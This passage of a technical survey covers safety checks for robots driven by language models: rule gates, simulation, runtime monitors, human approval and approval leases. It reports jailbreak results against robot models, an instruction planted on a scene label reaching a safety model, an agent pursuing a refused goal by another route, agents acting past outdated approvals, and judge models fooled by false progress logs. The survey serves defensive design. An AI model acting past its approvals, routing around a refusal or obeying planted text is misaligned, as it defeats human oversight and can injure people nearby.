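Later tests by others were less favourable. Li and colleagues report that on the RoboJailBench benchmark, RoboGuard cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak against a newer Google DeepMind robot model from 81% to 31%. It failed 94% of the time against requests that disguise their harmful purpose. RoboGuard's developers chose the rules, scenes and attacks for the original test, so a builder shouldn't expect its result to carry over to a different robot.

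Another poor result comes from the developers of a competing system, SafeGate. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, argue that rules catch only what somebody thought to write down. SafeGate therefore starts from hazards. A language model examines the command, the surroundings and the person being served, and lists possible physical, psychological, operational and consequential harms. Software matches each hazard to a template in a library that people maintain. A fixed decision gate then applies these rules in order:

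- If a severe hazard can't be prevented, it rejects the command.
- If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, it asks the user.
- If a hazard has no template, it stops until the user adds one.
- If critical information is missing, or the model is unsure about a critical hazard, it asks the user.
- Otherwise it authorises the command.

The third rule has a weakness, because the person who wants the job done also writes the missing safety template.

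For each authorised command, SafeGate compiles a task contract with three kinds of conditions. An invariant must hold throughout the task. If the task is cutting a strap, an invariant could be that nobody is within reach of the arm. A guard must hold before a particular action, and could require the robot to be at the packing table before the blade starts. An abort condition halts the robot at once, for example if the scanner has stopped sending data. SafeGate simulates the plan symbolically, updating the positions of objects and people after each step. It checks the conditions with a constraint solver, which determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold together. If repeated repairs don't produce a plan that meets the contract, SafeGate rejects the command.

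On a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. RoboGuard authorised 39 of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o, asked directly for a verdict, also authorised none, but it let through only about half of the safe ones. By the formula used earlier for clean records, zero failures in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3%. SafeGate's developers also built the benchmark and the first hazard library, which may have favoured their system. On ambiguous commands, where the right answer was to ask for more information, SafeGate asked only 28.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. This is a serious weakness for a robot with a blade, although Obi and colleagues interpret it as SafeGate being selective.

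SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a household simulator. All 30 were hazardous, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored just as well. RoboGuard let 28 of them through, mostly because its rules did not cover dangers from missing information or from the state the action would leave behind. Trials on a real robot showed that the whole chain can run on hardware, but the results were only qualitative and included no error rate.

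### Simulating the motion in the present scene

A plan can satisfy every rule and still fail physically, because a symbolic step such as "lift box" does not specify the path of the robot's elbow. To check the full motion, simulation software places the robot and the detected objects in a virtual copy of the workspace, often called a digital twin. It then runs the computed trajectory and tests for collisions, excessive force and falling objects. Li and colleagues describe a system for ABB industrial arms in which the manufacturer's simulator revealed errors that checks of the program text had missed, such as targets out of reach and a suction gripper that released parts at the wrong height.

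The simulator has to test for harm as well as success. Li and colleagues cite a set of simulated kitchen tasks in which between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety condition. A workshop simulation that checks only whether the box arrives would pass a run in which the box brushes the packer's head.

Researchers have measured how well success in simulation predicts success on the real machine for only a few systems. Li and colleagues report one study in which programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 trials on the real robot, and another in which 8 of the 10 tasks solved in simulation also worked in reality. In a study of robotic endoscopy, replays of recorded data appeared to support a new combination of controllers, but the combination failed all 16 physical attempts, each of which ended in an emergency stop. These studies counted completed tasks, not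 injuries, but they suggest that builders should expect a noticeable share of what passes in simulation to fail on the machine.

### What simulation misses

A simulation built from a robot's own perception omits whatever the robot fails to perceive, such as a glass panel or a cable hidden behind a box. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) builds simulations this way automatically, which makes it practical to simulate each new room, and its simulations helped people spot certain faulty plans. Developers also leave things out on purpose. In *Verify2Act* (2026), which checks plans for moving blocks, the digital twin moves each block straight to its destination without modeling the arm. It can predict where a block will end up, but not whether the arm's elbow will hit someone on the way.

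Wrong values for friction or mass in a simulation can make a dangerous motion look safe. Suppose the workshop robot is carrying the box on a flat tray and brakes at 2 m/s² for a person. A box on a level surface starts to slide when the deceleration exceeds μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². If the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.3, the simulated box stays put up to 2.9 m/s², so the motion passes. But if oil on the tray has lowered the real coefficient to 0.15, the box starts to slide at 1.5 m/s² and slides off the front. A builder can reduce this risk by running the simulation over the whole plausible range of friction and mass, and accepting the motion only if every run passes.

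The scene may also change after the scan, much as the dumping site closed after validation in the excavator study. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres during a 2-second simulation and 30 metres during a supervisor's 20-second approval. Just before releasing the motion, the gate should therefore repeat the parts of the check that depend on the scene.

The last gap is that many simulators check the robot's position only at separate moments. If a simulator checks a 2-metre movement at 41 evenly spaced points from start to finish, the points are 5 centimetres apart. A blade 1 centimetre wide could pass through a steel rod 2 centimetres thick midway between two points, and the simulator would detect no contact.

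A safety margin closes this gap. Between two neighbouring points the tool is never more than half the interval, 2.5 centimetres, from the nearest one. If everything is more than 2.5 centimetres from the tool at each checked point, the tool can't hit anything in between. In general, the margin must be at least:

m = vΔt/2

Here v is the speed of the fastest-moving part, which may be the far corner of a box that the arm is turning, and Δt is the time between checks, in this case 0.05 seconds. If another object moves too, its speed adds to v, so for a packer walking towards the tool at 1.5 metres per second the margin grows to 6.25 centimetres. Errors in the measured positions also add to the margin, so a camera error of 2 centimetres increases the original margin from 2.5 to 4.5 centimetres.

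Checking twice as many points halves the margin needed to cover the gaps between them but takes about twice the computing time. Another solution is to compute the swept volume, the entire space the arm passes through, and test that for collisions. *CoEnv* (2026) does this after running each program in a digital twin. It still ran every physical experiment under human supervision, with barriers and emergency stops, because the two checks reduce the risk but don't remove it.

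### Monitoring the motion as it runs

Some of the facts that determine whether a motion is safe don't exist yet when the gate approves or rejects it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Before it has sensor data, a system can check a plan only against the user's intent and the rules. With sensor data, it can check whether the surroundings are suitable. It can check speed, force and distance only during the motion, as they develop. They conclude that a single check can't cover all three stages. A single program that ran at every stage would still contain three separate checks.

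Qin's group simulated problems that arose during a motion, such as excessive force or a person approaching, after the gate had correctly approved the command. Without a runtime monitor, the last of these checks, the robot continued unsafely every time. With the full system in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, it did so 22.2% of the time. In a further test, removing only the monitor returned the figure to 100%, although the gate still intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions.

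The monitor detected about two-thirds of cases of excessive speed or force, but only 24.2% of cases in which a person came too close. It checked for people only when the configuration declared the space shared, so a wrong setting would have left them undetected. The researchers also set the chance of detection in the simulator, so the percentages can't predict how well a real scanner would do. SafeGate's monitor checks conditions only before and after each action. If a packer stepped into the robot's path during a four-second drive, the monitor would not react until the drive ended.

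A monitor also needs a safe fallback for when it detects a problem. The Simplex architecture, a long-established design in control engineering, provides one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a basic arrangement in which a capable but unverified controller runs the machine, and a simple, verifiable one takes over when the machine approaches an unsafe state. *ADMITBench* (2026) explains that a variant called Black-Box Simplex works even when nobody can inspect the capable controller. This variant therefore suits a language model that the builder rents over the internet.

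The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. In the workshop, the simple controller only brakes. With a packer walking towards it, the robot needs about 1.45 metres to stop safely, as calculated earlier. If the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds, the gap can shrink by another 2.5 centimetres before the next check, so the monitor should switch when the gap is just under 1.5 metres.

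The simple controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can reliably recover. If engineers can prove only a small region, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller early and often, and the capable controller has little time in control. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for mobile robots by computing the region for the current context and choosing between several trusted controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the same kind of arrangement, because testing and proofs at the design stage can't guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations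 its designers foresaw.

Simplex replaces the whole command. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention, which changes the command only as much as safety requires. Engineers define a function h of the machine's state x that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. A command u is acceptable if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. (The general form allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) The inequality lets the safety margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. It follows that h never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), so a machine that starts in a safe state never crosses the boundary. At each cycle, a filter picks the acceptable command closest to the one that the main controller wanted.

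For the workshop robot, let h be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres, and let α be 1 per second. If the robot drives towards the person at speed v and the person walks towards it at speed w, then ḣ = −(v + w), and the inequality becomes v ≤ h − w. The robot's own speed limit is 1 metre per second.

| Distance to person | Highest speed, person standing still | Highest speed, person approaching at 1.5 m/s |
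|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | −0.5 m/s (backing away) |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | −1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s (impossible) |

As the last entry shows, the guarantee holds only if an acceptable command always exists. A robot with its back to a wall has none when somebody keeps walking towards it. The example also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, but a real design has to include braking and delay in h.

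According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), control barrier functions are fast to compute, and researchers have already added them to models that turn images and language directly into robot movements. This makes them useful for robots that produce no readable command to check. However, Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can make the machine chatter, switching rapidly between corrections. They also depend on correct measurements.

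### Checks that rely on a language model

Safety Chip, RoboGuard and SafeGate all use a language model in the check, and the effect of a model error depends on where they use it. In Safety Chip, the model translates the rules in advance, and an expert can correct the translation. In RoboGuard, the model writes new formulas while the robot works, and nobody reviews them. In SafeGate, the model lists the hazards for a decision gate. The gate always gives the same answer for the same list, but it can't assess a pipe hazard if the model overlooks the pipes.

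These errors are hard to notice because the output looks correct. In one benchmark cited by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Software could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% matched the meaning of the original. Newer models probably do better, but a format check still can't show whether a well-formed rule is the right one. Attackers could also exploit the safety model's inputs. RoboGuard keeps the user's words away from its safety model, but that model still reads a map of the scene. If the mapping software copies a label's text into the map, an instruction planted on the label could reach the safety model.

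Even so, a separate review by a language model can be valuable. In a test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm by setting joint positions. It refused none of 15 hazardous trials and completed the harm in four. When the researchers showed it the same starting images and asked beforehand whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 hazardous ones and accepted all 15 harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues built gates that use a separate learned model to score proposed actions. On 92 simulated tasks, these gates lowered GPT-6 Astra's harm rate from 11.23% to zero. The weaker GPT-6 Luna's rate fell from 61.23% to 12.68%, which is still far too high for a robot working near people.

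Models that judge whether a robot's task succeeded tend to report success too often, according to studies reviewed by Li and colleagues. They are also easy to mislead. When a robot was losing progress, adding one log line with a false report of progress turned correct verdicts into wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line. Nobody has shown that models reviewing a command in advance are equally biased, but a builder should test for this.

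Adding a second model as a reviewer helps less than it seems. If two checks each miss 5% of dangerous commands independently, together they miss 0.25%. If both run on the same model and fail on the same commands, they still miss 5%. Bensalem and colleagues warn that even different models may fail together, because leading models share much of their training data. They recommend basing the control barrier function on a separate model of the machine's motion that shares nothing with the language model.

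A language model is safest in this check when it can only add restrictions. It may refuse a command, raise the command's irreversibility class or lower its speed limit, but it should never be able to waive a fixed limit or skip the simulation. The other tests still apply if the model wrongly approves a command, and if it wrongly refuses one, the machine does not carry it out until someone looks into the refusal.

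## Asking a person to confirm

Human confirmation means that an authorised person approves a particular command before the machine moves. It is needed because a command can pass every test in rules and simulation and still be unwanted. For example, the customer may have asked for the box to stay sealed, or the strap may hold something that the camera and simulator both missed. Confirmation adds information that the earlier checks didn't include, but it depends on someone who may be tired, busy or bored.

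### Held commands and their approvers

Fixed rules should determine which commands the gate holds, just as a fixed table sets their class. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a design guide for software agents, adds a security reason: untrusted content could lead a language model to rate a request as low-risk. The workshop robot's gate uses the class table to hold class 2 commands for one approver and class 3 commands for two.

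The agent must not be able to bypass confirmation. In RCAN's protocol, a command that needs confirmation stays pending until someone with the role of owner or higher signs an authorisation. Until then, the agent can neither resend the command nor raise its own role.

In HDP-P, the approver is the person who delegated the authority. The approver should also know the hazards of the task, have a clear view of where it happens and be free to refuse without having to justify the delay. A packer who is waiting for the box is therefore a poor choice. RCAN can also require proof that the approver is nearby, using a camera, proximity sensor or beacon and a signed timestamp. This check suits the strap cut because someone near the table may notice a hand that the camera misses, as long as she stands outside the arm's reach.

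### What the approver sees

Approval requests often show a command but not its effect, which the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of file problems caused by agents, links 31 of the reports to such prompts. It gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, which can contain any code. "Cut strap, box 14" has the same weakness, since it reads the same whether the blade is at the box or at the steel pipes.

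A post on IET EngX, an online forum for engineers, recommends giving the reviewer a short packet with the proposed action, the key inputs, the reason, what happens next and how to undo it. If the machine can injure people, the packet also needs to give the location, the people nearby and the worst outcome. For the strap cut, the screen might show the following.

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
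| Motion | The blade moves 6 cm at 0.1 m/s | The computed trajectory |
| Place | Packing table, with the planned cut drawn on a live picture | Fixed camera and measured robot position |
| People | Nobody within reach, nearest person 4.2 m away | Laser scanner, 0.1 s ago |
| Worst outcome | The blade cuts a hand, or the wrong strap releases a load | A hazard list that people maintain |
| Simulation | No contact in any run, but the space behind the box is not visible | The simulator |
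| Undo | Not possible | The class table |

None of these entries comes from the agent's account of what it is doing. If the agent has mistaken the pipe strap for the box strap, its explanation will contain the same mistake, and a planted instruction could supply a persuasive reason. The screen can show the agent's reason last, labelled as the agent's. The full record should be available too, but AWS advises highlighting the key factors so that reviewers don't need to search through raw logs.

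Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A screen that accepts approval with one tap but requires a written explanation for every refusal would similarly encourage people to approve actions they should refuse.

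### Time limits and silence

The approver needs enough time to look at the picture and think. There is no general figure for how long that takes, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. A builder can time approvers on realistic requests and set a limit that lets the slowest careful ones finish. In the workshop, the supervisor might have 60 seconds, after which the request goes to a deputy for another 60. If neither answers, the gate refuses the command and the robot retracts the blade. A late approval has no effect, so the agent must send a new request with a new picture.

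A supervisor who doesn't respond may be at lunch, cut off by a network failure, unaware of the alert or still unsure. In none of these cases has she agreed to the cut. Wrongly executing a cut may also sever someone's finger, whereas wrongly refusing one only delays the work by a few minutes. If silence counted as consent, an attacker could get any command approved by jamming the supervisor's connection. Helixar Labs therefore requires a time-out to trigger a safe stop. AWS likewise recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a comparable default. According to its help page *permission modes*, unattended runs deny any call that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance.

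Stopping does not always put a robot in a safe state. A robot that freezes with a box above the packer's head, or in front of a fire door, creates a new hazard. The agent should ask for confirmation when the robot can wait safely, in this case after it has set the box on the table and before the blade comes out. Helixar Labs also warns that a malicious or faulty approver could stall a robot indefinitely by never answering. A defined safe state limits the harm from this, although the work still stops.

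The gate also has to handle refusals, because the agent may try to achieve the same result another way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the supervisor refuses to let the arm cut the strap, the gate should also block the arm from tearing it off. It can do so by recording the refusal as a restriction on the outcome, "box 14 stays closed", and checking every later command against it until a person lifts it.

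### A gate that waits and a person who judges

Engineers can thoroughly test whether a gate waits for a person's answer. They can withhold the answer, send it late, cut the network or forge a signature, and check each time that the machine stays still. Qin's simulated test was of this kind, since a random draw replaced the person. RCAN presents its pending-and-authorise procedure as satisfying the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, but the procedure alone guarantees only that the machine waits. Testing whether the person approves the right commands requires experiments on people.

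Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Automation*, Skitka reports NASA-funded experiments in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. The aid still helped overall, with 88.67 correct responses per 100 events compared with 83.68 without it. However, it helped on the events it handled correctly, whereas an approver's job is to catch the errors.

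A second experiment, with 144 students, tested remedies. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor telling the students they must verify made a difference. Explaining the bias and its typical errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't help them notice unannounced events.

Students have little at stake in such tasks, and trained staff may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine human studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts working on tasks that matched their jobs. Where studies with such experts did find the bias, it was much weaker. This is a good reason to choose approvers who know the work and care about the result.

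Most published figures on human approval of agents' requests come from software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

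Anthropic published these results to justify an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, while a supervisor standing beside a blade has stronger reasons to check carefully. Even so, the fall during a session is what we would expect from fatigue, and a person approving 400 robot requests in a shift would go far past the fiftieth request.

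People did better in an experiment with more varied requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of the seven. People in all groups reported a high sense of control, so an approver's confidence is weak evidence that the approvals are sound.

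### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

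The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could act. Even after that second, the car would brake fully only if doing so could prevent the crash.

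The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

She had already completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. According to the NTSB, people become worse at detecting a system's failures as those failures become rarer, so a more reliable system can make its supervisor less watchful. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention to rare events for hours. Watching a show was a deliberate breach of the rules, but it was foreseeable, because Uber's occasional checks of its in-car cameras had caught 18 operators breaking the phone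 policy in less than a year.

Uber had also removed other protections. Five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

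The operator's role was to veto the car's behaviour, and when she did nothing, the car drove on. Uber later put a second operator back in the car, installed a camera that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

### Approving commands, plans or exceptions

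*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Approving a whole plan falls between the two, and any approval can require a second person.

| Arrangement | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | Few requests, each with a serious or irreversible effect | Habit sets in as requests multiply |
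| Whole plan | Steps and surroundings are known in advance | The plan or the scene may change |
| Supervision with a veto | Slow motion that is safe even if the supervisor does nothing | Attention fades, and reactions take time |
| Two people | Rare class 3 commands | The second person may rely on the first |

With plan approval, a person makes one considered decision instead of many quick ones. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because the work is poor, not because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval as one of several ways to interrupt users less often. In the workshop, the supervisor could approve the whole trip to the packing table, but the cut would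 still need its own confirmation. If the agent departs from the plan, the approval should lapse.

For a veto, the supervisor's reaction time becomes the delay in the clearance formula used earlier. If she needs 2 seconds to notice a problem and press a button, the workshop robot needs 2.45 metres to stop short of someone standing still when it moves at 1 metre per second, and about 0.7 metres at 0.25 metres per second. A veto can therefore work for slow lifting in an open area, if the runtime monitor and the safety functions can stop the robot without her. It doesn't suit the cut, which is over before she could react.

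Two approvers are much better than one only if they judge independently. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives an example in which one inspector finds 70% of faults and two independent inspectors find 91%, since both must miss a fault for it to get through (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). In Cymek's experiments, people searched images for rare targets, alone or in pairs. Second inspectors searched for significantly less time when they could see the first inspector's marks. When they couldn't see them, Cymek found no sign that either inspector relied on the other. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both cases, but with more false alarms when the second inspector couldn't see the first's marks.

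In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, pairs who monitored the same screen made as many errors as individuals. For class 3 commands, the second approver should therefore answer without seeing the first answer, preferably using a separate view of the scene.

### The arithmetic of a reviewer's shift

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of requests and on how the gate selects them. All rates here are assumed. If an agent makes 400 requests in a shift, 2 of them unsafe, a reviewer who sees all 400 and catches 60% of the unsafe ones lets an average of 0.8 through. If the gate's rules instead leave 20 requests that include both unsafe ones, and the reviewer has time to catch 90%, the average falls to 0.2. In general, the expected number of unsafe commands that pass is

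E = U(1 − s·c)

where U is the number of unsafe requests, s the share of them that the gate holds for review and c the share of those that the reviewer catches.

| Requests reviewed | Unsafe ones among them | Reviewer catches | Unsafe commands that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 90% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 400 | 2 | 13.6% | 1.7 |

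At these rates, sorting reduces harm only if the gate holds more than two-thirds of the unsafe requests (0.6 ÷ 0.9). If only one of the two unsafe requests is among the 20, the result is worse than reviewing everything, because the other runs without review. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) likewise concludes that, for software agents, fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

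The calculation also assumes that a reviewer with fewer requests catches more of the unsafe ones. Visual search experiments give this some support, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Sorting raises the share of unsafe requests from 0.5% to 10%. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can still miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images contain one, so a 90% catch rate is optimistic without training.

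Yan's experiment gives a more direct reason for caution. In a third group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed the other 10, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. These participants approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among those who reviewed all 18 actions. People may have wanted some of the excessive actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so the result may not carry over to physical danger. Even so, a builder should measure the catch rate instead of assuming that a shorter list improves it.

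Planted unsafe requests can be used to estimate how often a supervisor catches real ones. Cymek notes that airport security staff see fake threats mixed with real X-ray images. A workshop could similarly add one unsafe test request to each shift, which the gate would block even if the supervisor approved it. If the supervisor refused 45 of these requests over 50 shifts, their true catch rate would probably be between about 79% and 96%.

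Such tests may also keep approvers alert, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one set of seven remedies in which only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. For a robot that can wait safely, a few more unnecessary refusals are acceptable in exchange for better detection.

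Even in the favourable case, where 0.2 unsafe commands pass per shift, 50 would pass in a year of 250 shifts. The trust tier, the fixed limits and the safety functions still have to prevent most of these from hurting anyone.

### The case against mandatory confirmation

One objection to confirmation is delay. At 20 seconds each, even 20 approvals take almost 7 minutes of a shift, and the robot stands idle whenever the approver is busy. Waiting can also be dangerous if the held command would prevent harm, such as backing away from a person. Builders can largely avoid these problems by never requiring confirmation for a stop or another protective movement, and by asking for approval of the next task while the robot is still driving. They can also make a command less hazardous, so that it no longer needs approval. Software developers do this by confining an agent to a sandbox, an isolated area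 where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts with sandboxing. For a robot arm, the equivalent is a fenced cell that people can't enter while the arm moves.

A more serious objection is that people approve requests out of habit, and a person who approves everything adds delay without adding safety. Tired users also remove the check themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and nearly all of these rules permitted practically anything. Critics can reasonably ask why a builder should keep a human reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands when an automated one catches 89%.

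That argument is strong for routine software commands but weaker for a blade, because the 89% comes from text commands on a computer, and an automated reviewer of physical scenes may miss the same hazards as the agent. Builders can also use both kinds of review, with an automated reviewer refusing the commands it recognises as dangerous and a person deciding the few irreversible ones that remain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Where standing permissions are unavoidable, AWS advises limiting each to a specific command, set of details or resource, and excluding high-risk operations or requiring regular reconfirmation.

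The third objection is that confirmation shifts blame. In the Tempe case, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the board described a loss of vigilance that was bound to happen, yet listed the operator who suffered it first among the causes. A company could exploit this pattern by adding an approval button mainly so that the blame for an accident falls on whoever pressed it.

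An approver bears some responsibility for ignoring a hazard that was plainly visible on the screen. But it isn't fair to blame her for missing a pipe strap that the picture didn't show, or for a mistake on the four-hundredth request of a shift that her employer designed. The organisation should therefore keep a record of what the screen showed, limit the number of requests per hour and never penalise a cautious refusal. If tests with planted unsafe requests show that approvers catch few of them, the organisation should redesign the task, for example by slowing the machine or fencing it off, before it disciplines anyone for missing one.

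## Tying an approval to the exact motion that runs

As with the closed dumping site, an approval can be out of date by the time the machine moves. The software may also compute a new trajectory that the approver never saw. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a fact and relies on it after it has changed.

One remedy is a lease, a permission that expires, can be used only once, and applies to one exact motion. The gate issues the lease after the motion passes its checks, and verifies it again just before the machine moves. Heydari Shahna and colleagues developed and tested this method for their simulated excavator.

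### Approvals that no longer fit

Software agents can already take actions that don't match their approvals. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, reviewed 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent went on to do. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

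Builders can't rely on the agent to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule, then changed the facts behind an approval partway through. When notified in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions. Without a notice, all five models mostly finished the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. Safeguards around the agent have had modest success. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) combined three of them, including monitoring the checked data for changes, and lowered the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

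Checking each fact separately at the last moment isn't enough either. Suppose the supervisor approves a cut with the box at the left end of the table. Someone moves the box to the right end, and she approves a cut there but then withdraws that approval. The left-end approval is still live but doesn't fit the box's position, while the right-end approval fits but is no longer live. A gate that separately checks whether any approval is live and whether any approval fits the position would allow the cut. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and requires a single approval to meet every condition.

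### The mission contract and the lease

In the excavator study, the operator first issues a mission contract, a numbered document that lists the permitted dumping areas, skills and numeric limits. Within that contract, the operator grants a permission that expires and can withdraw it at any time. After the language model proposes an action and the trusted program generates the motion, software checks sampled points of the motion against the limits of the joints, hydraulic cylinders and oil flow.

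The gate also tracks where each detail of the action came from. The skill, destination and units must come from a trusted command, while sensor readings may fill in only the numbers the contract leaves open. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses a similar rule and gives the example of a hospital robot that reads a printed notice saying the nurses' station has closed and giving another destination. The new route may be safe, but nobody with authority has approved it. In 240 attack trials, two language models followed a planted change of this kind 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The trials tested only the models' proposals and the gate's decisions, without a robot or a simulator.

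The lease relies on two standard tools, a hash and a message authentication code. The hash is the digital fingerprint that HDP-P also uses, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. The message authentication code is a short code that software computes from a message and a secret key, so anyone with the key can detect a forged or altered message.

The gate computes one such code over the whole lease, so changing any part invalidates it.

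| Part of the lease | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of the action | Approval for one dumping area serves for another |
| Hash of the motion | Someone substitutes a different path to the same place |
| Hash of the starting state | Someone substitutes a different record of where the machine stood during the checks |
| Hash of the mission contract | The motion runs under rules that have since changed |
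| The operator's permission | The motion runs after a withdrawal |
| Tolerance for joint drift | The motion starts from too far away |
| Random number | Someone uses the same lease twice |
| Issue and expiry times | An old approval takes effect much later |

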